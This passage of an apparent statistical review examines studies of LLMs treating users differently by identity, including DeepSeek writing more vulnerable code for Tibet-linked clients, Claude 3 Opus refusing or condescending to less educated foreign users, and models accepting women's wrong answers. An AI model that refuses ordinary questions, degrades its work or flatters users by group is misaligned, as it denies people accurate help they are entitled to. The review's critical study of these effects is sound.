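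| Assumption | p-value for the Tibet result |
|---|---|
| The 19% baseline also comes from 250 responses | 0.03 |
| The 19% baseline is exact | 0.001 |
| *Bonferroni threshold for 120 comparisons* | *0.0004* |

Neither p-value meets the threshold. If all 120 additions were harmless, the highest of the 120 flaw rates would typically be near 25%, and at least one would reach 27.2% in about one audit in nine. The Tibet result is therefore a little higher than the usual maximum, but chance could have produced it.

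Results for each task could change this conclusion in either direction. Both versions used the same tasks, so differences in difficulty cancel out. If difficulty accounts for half of the variance, the two p-values fall to about 0.002 and 0.000003, and the second easily meets the threshold. But the effect of the Tibet cue may also vary between tasks. If its standard deviation across tasks is 15 points, the p-values rise again to about 0.016 and 0.003. CrowdStrike has not published the task-level data needed to check either assumption.

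Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, a newsletter on the legal site Lawfare, suspects that CrowdStrike picked out particularly bad results. He points out that the 27.2% figure applies to one very specific scenario, and he assumes that the unpublished rates for Taiwan, Hong Kong and the rest of the Tibet prompts were lower.

Press figures from two months earlier partly rebut his argument and partly support it. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* relays them from the Washington Post. Code for an industrial control system run by the Islamic State militant group was flawed 42.1% of the time, so Tibet was not the most extreme example available. But such code was already flawed 22.8% of the time when no group or place was named. If the two sets of figures come from the same experiment, the words "industrial control system"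 account for nearly half of the 8.2-point gap. The remaining 4.4 points have a p-value of about 0.26.

The Islamic State result is stronger, though refusals complicate it. DeepSeek refused 61% of requests for that group, which would leave about 98 answers out of 250. No whole number out of 250 gives 42.1%, but 40 out of 95 does, so the percentage probably covers only the answered requests. If so, p is about 0.0004, right at the Bonferroni threshold. The answered requests may also be an unusual mix of tasks, and worse output for a terrorist group is not necessarily a result of Chinese politics.

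### What pooling could show

Testing the 120 additions separately wastes information, because many of them are related. CrowdStrike's list contains 13 specific organisations, 11 generic clients and 8 geopolitical phrases such as "based in Tibet" or "run by Uyghurs". The total of 121 prompts, including one with no addition, is consistent with a design that used each specific organisation alone and combined 12 client options (11 generic clients or none) with 9 phrase options (8 phrases or none), since 13 + 12 × 9 = 121.

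If so, each phrase appeared in 12 versions and 3,000 responses. Comparing these with the 3,000 responses that lacked a phrase could reveal a gap of about 3 points if the phrase affects every task equally, or about 7 points if its effect varies from task to task as much as in the example above.

The direction of the results would also be informative. If all 12 Tibet versions had more flaws than the same 12 versions without Tibet, chance would be a poor explanation, because 12 coin tosses all land the same way only about once in 2,000 attempts. CrowdStrike states that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong led to significantly less secure code. It may have pooled the versions to reach that conclusion, but it reports no statistical test, correction for multiple comparisons or pooled flaw rate.

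CrowdStrike's second example adds little evidence because the requests it compares differ in the task as well as the client. DeepSeek repeatedly built a website for Uyghurs without working access controls, while a website for a football fan club had milder flaws.

### The grader and the refusals

A language model scored each response from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). One CrowdStrike employee scored 85 randomly chosen responses by the same rules. Compared with those scores, the model identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy. With so few labels, the 95% interval is about 83% to 95%.

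The labels were also fewer than the versions of the prompt, so they can't show whether the grader treated Tibet differently. A grader that passed 90% of sound programs for Tibet and 100% of those with no client would by itself create a gap of about eight points. That difference in pass rates would be large, but context can strongly affect security graders' verdicts, and CrowdStrike doesn't state whether its grader saw the client's description.

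An accuracy of 91% and an F1 score of 0.89 for vulnerable code also imply that at least 36% of the 85 labelled responses were vulnerable, well above the 19% and 27.2% in the main result. Perhaps the sample included weaker models, or the check used a broader definition of "vulnerable". Either way, the accuracy figure may not apply to severe flaws in DeepSeek's code.

The 45% refusal rate for Falun Gong is much firmer evidence. Western models almost always complied with the same requests. Even if the rate comes from only 250 responses, its 95% confidence interval is about 39% to 51%. Refusals are also easy to recognise. In some cases the model drafted a detailed plan in its reasoning and then replied only that it could not help.

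However, refusals make the flaw rate for Falun Gong hard to interpret. If a quarter of the code that DeepSeek did write for the group was vulnerable, counting refusals as secure responses would give a flaw rate of about 14%, below the 19% baseline. CrowdStrike doesn't explain how it counted refusals.

### Attempts to repeat the finding

*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, by gersonkroiz, describes a small replication in which researchers ran 20 tasks five times with each of three cues, two from CrowdStrike and one control. A model grader found no noticeable difference. But with 100 responses per cue, a rise from 19% to 27.2% would reach significance only about 28% of the time.

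The grader also rated 85% of the code written without a cue as vulnerable. The researchers suspected that the tasks were too hard or the grading instructions poor, while a commenter who read the code thought it really was that insecure. If a cue multiplied the odds of a flaw by the same factor as in CrowdStrike's example, the rate would rise from 85% to only about 90%, and the test would detect that increase about one time in five.

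The researchers then tried a yes-or-no security question for each task and ran a scanner on code from 282 other tasks. Neither showed a difference. The scanner test could easily have missed a real one. If the scanner caught 18% of vulnerabilities, as in the benchmark mentioned earlier, the test's power to detect CrowdStrike's gap was about 14%. gersonkroiz rightly cautions that the team had no security background and that CrowdStrike left out many details of its study design.

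The same post also reports that, on ordinary software problems, DeepSeek worked normally for a company that promoted Falun Gong and began to refuse only when the prompt called the group terrorist. This is hard to reconcile with CrowdStrike's 45% refusal rate, although the tasks and prompts were different.

The difference might also come from how each team ran the model. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to 100 questions on topics sensitive in China. DeepSeek-R1's answers differed from those of other models, but answers from a copy hosted on Amazon's cloud service did not. The audit didn't test code, but a replication should still use the same deployment as the original study, in which CrowdStrike ran the downloadable model directly.

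Booz Allen (2026), a consulting firm that works for the US government, ran a larger follow-up with more than 2,800 trials on four Chinese models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to its technical appendix, it used the same system-prompt wording as CrowdStrike, with 27 combinations of client and place in two languages. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026) reports the results. When the models built an administration page, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder added about 130% more vulnerabilities for a US government agency than for a generic user. MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro showed smaller increases. Claude's code became more secure, and the fourth Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, had the lowest vulnerability score of all five.

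Those numbers are weak evidence. If the 2,800 trials were divided evenly, each model had about 20 per combination, or about 10 if the total covers both languages. With 20 responses per version and a 20% flaw rate, a test could reliably detect only gaps of about 40 percentage points or more. The 130% figure comes from a single task. If each Chinese model were equally likely to get better or worse, at least three of the four would get worse by chance 31% of the time. Booz Allen, which sells AI evaluation services, calls its results a snapshot from one experiment.

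Booz Allen's study doesn't quite replicate CrowdStrike's. Tom's Hardware reports that in CrowdStrike's tests, DeepSeek wrote its most secure code for American clients, but Booz Allen found that a later DeepSeek model did worse for an American client. The models and tasks differ, so both results may be right, but they don't show a single pattern. Refusals are more consistent across the two studies. Help Net Security reports average refusal rates on politically sensitive tasks of between 8% and 80% for the four Chinese models, compared with 2% for Claude.

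In October 2026 another test of Qwen3-Coder found a gap in the same direction as Booz Allen's. Arghire (2026), in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code When Told It's for US Contractor*, reports that the model's code was 19% more likely to be hackable when the client was a US defence contractor. If this is a relative increase on a flaw rate of 20%, the gap is 3.8 percentage points, and detecting it would take about 1,860 responses per version. The two tests measured different things, but a drop from Booz Allen's 130% to 19% is what one would expect if Booz Allen's smaller test had overestimated a real effect.

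### Users described as less educated or foreign

Poole-Dayan and colleagues marked multiple-choice answers against a key, which avoids the problem of a biased grader. They placed a short biography before each question. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the small Llama 3 8B on 1,000 science questions from SciQ and 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions.

The table gives the percentage of SciQ questions that each model answered correctly. A range means that the results for a male and a female name differed.

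| User described as | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No description | 96.2 | 88.7 | 95.6 |
| Highly educated, US | 95.8–96.0 | 89.1–90.2 | 95.0–95.2 |
| Highly educated, Iran | 96.1–96.5 | 89.3–89.7 | 91.3–92.9 |
| Highly educated, China | 95.9–96.1 | 90.3–90.8 | 95.3–95.7 |
| Less educated, US | 93.7–94.1 | 75.4 | 91.6–92.3 |
| Less educated, Iran | 93.1–93.6 | 74.8–76.7 | 79.8–80.1 |
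| Less educated, China | 93.9–94.1 | 73.7–74.1 | 82.8–84.8 |

Claude's losses of 11 to 16 points for less educated users from Iran and China are far too large to be noise on 1,000 questions, and they would remain significant after any reasonable correction for multiple comparisons. GPT-4's losses of two to three points are less certain. When each is tested separately, with one answer per question, the p-values are between about 0.002 and 0.03.

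The paper's significance marks start at p < 0.1, a lenient threshold, and the paper mentions no correction for multiple comparisons. Across the three main accuracy tables, 46 of 96 comparisons carry a mark, while chance alone would produce about 10. Seven of the 46 are improvements, including better TruthfulQA scores from Claude for highly educated Chinese users.

The tests also seem to count repeated answers to a question as independent. For example, Claude's 82.2% for one of those Chinese users is marked as significant at p < 0.01 against a baseline of 78.2%, but the same scores from 817 questions answered once in each version would give p = 0.04. The chi-square test has the opposite fault of ignoring the pairing of questions, which makes it less sensitive than it could be. Neither fault casts doubt on Claude's largest gaps.

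The biographies are a bigger weakness than the tests. The table represents each group with one text and two names, so a thousand questions can measure the effect of that text precisely without showing how the model treats the group. The highly educated biographies came from real doctoral students, while the researchers generated the less educated ones with a language model and edited them, so some of the apparent effect of education could be due to style.

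Poole-Dayan and colleagues ran a second comparison that deals with this. They wrote pairs of biographies with similar language and the same hobbies, changing only the education. On SciQ, the less educated member of the pair made this difference:

| User's country | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | +0.8 points | +6.8 | −2.4 |
| Iran | −0.6 | −11.0 | −25.5 |

Claude's accuracy loss for less educated Iranian users is even larger here, while GPT-4's small loss disappears and Llama's changes sign between countries. Llama also answered only 67.4% of the questions correctly for the highly educated American in this comparison, 21 points below its score with no biography, though the other highly educated American biography had caused no loss. Something in the text other than low education affected Llama, and control biographies would have helped to identify it.

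Many of Claude's lost points came from refusals, which count against accuracy. Averaged over both question sets, Claude refused less educated foreign users about seven percentage points more often than when no user was described, while its accuracy for less educated Iranian and Chinese users fell by about 11 points. Refusals may therefore explain around two-thirds of the loss. In some of them, Claude cited the user's background and said it didn't want to mislead them, although it answered the same question correctly for others. The researchers read the refusals and marked 43.7% of Claude's replies to less educated users as condescending or mocking.

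All three models date from early 2024 and are now several generations old. The study is good evidence that a widely used model once gave some described users much worse answers. It can't show that current models do the same, and its GPT-4 results suggest that the problem varied between models even then.

### Personas taking an exam

Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, also used an answer key, but found almost no significant differences. They tested Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o Mini, Qwen 2.5 Plus and Mixtral 8x22B on 18 subjects from the MMLU exam, with 100 questions per subject. The prompts assigned a sex, an ethnicity or a migrant status. Comparing every pair within those three categories took 720 McNemar tests. Five were significant, and two remained significant after a Bonferroni correction within each category.

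This is little evidence of how models treat *users*, because the prompt described the model ("You are a female"). The prompt tests whether a model plays a less knowledgeable character, not whether it gives a less accurate answer to a woman.

The tests were also weak. With 100 questions and 10% discordance, one test has 80% power only for gaps of about 8.5 points or more. The researchers found just five significant results, which reflects this weakness. At the 5% level, 720 tests with no real effects should produce about 36 false positives. McNemar's test can't reach significance with fewer than four discordant pairs, or six in its exact version, and at the low temperature they used, many comparisons may have had too few. Qwen, for instance, scored 96% in psychology with every persona.

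Correcting for all 720 tests would have been much stricter. The exact version of the test would then need at least 15 discordant pairs to reach significance, even if all of them favoured the same persona.

Pooling the subjects gives a much more informative result, and the published scores make part of that calculation possible. Averaging all 18 subjects gives the following accuracy on 1,800 questions:

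| Persona | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o Mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.1% | 70.2% |
| Female | 66.8% | 70.2% |
| Male | 66.8% | 69.8% |
| Range over the four ethnicities | 66.1–67.1% | 69.7–70.3% |
| Range over the three migrant types | 66.9–67.6% | 69.5–70.6% |

No two personas in the same category differ by more than 1.1 points. If discordance were 10%, the 90% interval for the gap between the female and male personas would extend about 1.2 points on either side of the measured value, and both models would pass an equivalence test with a two-point margin. The data can probably support a claim of equivalence within two points, although the 720 separate tests could not have established this.

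Two further experiments did describe the user. In one, the user gave an answer to an exam question and asked whether it was correct. Wherever the difference between the sexes was significant, the models accepted a woman's answer more often than a man's, including when it was wrong. Sorokovikova and colleagues suggest that the models may agree more readily with users from groups that are often targets of bias. Telling a user that a wrong answer is right makes the output worse, and a test that only asked the models to answer questions would not detect this.

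In the other experiment, users asked what salary to request in a job interview. Of 400 comparisons between personas, 111 were significant, compared with about 20 expected by chance. Women often got lower figures than men. But this question has no answer key, and each comparison repeated one prompt 30 times, so the results show that the model responds consistently to that wording, not how often its answers are flawed.

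### User names in ChatGPT

OpenAI's 2024 study is now mainly of historical interest, since its models have long been superseded, but its prompts were the most realistic of the four. Eloundou and colleagues took real ChatGPT requests and generated new replies as if the user had a different name. GPT-4o then rated replies by the smaller GPT-4o mini on nine criteria, including accuracy, completeness and clarity. The study's null result on quality comes from these ratings.

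The study set aside 100,000 random prompts for its overall evaluations. If the quality comparison used them all, and if one response passed and the other failed in 10% of pairs, it could have detected a gap of about 0.3 percentage points. Low power is therefore unlikely to explain the null result, though a formal equivalence test would have been more convincing.

The main uncertainty is the grader, which came from the same family as the model it graded, so the two may have shared blind spots. The researchers compared its ratings of stereotypes and style with those of human raters, but did not do the same for its quality scores. For harmful gender stereotypes, its ratings had a correlation of 0.86 with the average human rating. For racial stereotypes, the correlation was 0.75 in comparisons of Asian and white names, 0.67 for Black and white names, and only 0.34 for Hispanic and white names.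 The best graders from Meta and Anthropic did about as well on gender, and some of Meta's did considerably better on the Hispanic comparison.

A separate analysis in the same study did find differences that bear on completeness. With the genders hidden, GPT-4o looked for features that were more common in replies to one gender. It then compared replies on these features, where 50% would mean no difference. It chose the reply to the female name as using simpler language 52.1% of the time, and the reply to the male name as including additional context 51.4% of the time and more specific examples 51.3% of the time. These differences remained significant after a Bonferroni correction.

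The differences are tiny, and human raters might not notice them. The grader's ratings of "simpler language" had a correlation of only 0.48 with human ratings, and Eloundou and colleagues treat the analysis as a proof of concept. A simpler reply may also be better. Even so, overall quality scores can show no detectable gap between user groups when one group systematically receives slightly less detail.

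This study may have found much less than Poole-Dayan and colleagues did because the chatbot received the cue about the user differently. They put a whole biography directly before the question. In one of OpenAI's two set-ups, the name came with an instruction saying that the user's profile was irrelevant to 99% of requests and telling the model not to mention it unless the request was directly related. The study also used only first names, and removed prompts and replies that revealed the user's gender or race. Its result covers only the effect of a name and leaves out differences in how people write and what they ask about.

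### The four studies compared

The detectable gaps below were calculated for this report at 80% power. They assume perfect grading, one answer per question in the two exam studies, and 10% discordance for the last two rows.

| Study | Smallest detectable gap | Multiple comparisons | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | 11 points for one cue, 17 after Bonferroni correction | 120 cues, no correction described | Language model, checked against 85 labels from one person |
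| Poole-Dayan and colleagues | About 3 points on SciQ and 6 on TruthfulQA (for Claude) | 96 in the main accuracy tables, no correction mentioned | Answer key, with refusals counted against accuracy |
| Sorokovikova and colleagues | 8.5 points for one subject, 2 for all subjects together | 720, corrected only within each persona category | Answer key |
| Eloundou and colleagues | About 0.3 points if all 100,000 prompts were used | Nine criteria by gender and race, none significant | Language model from the same family, with no human check of quality scores |
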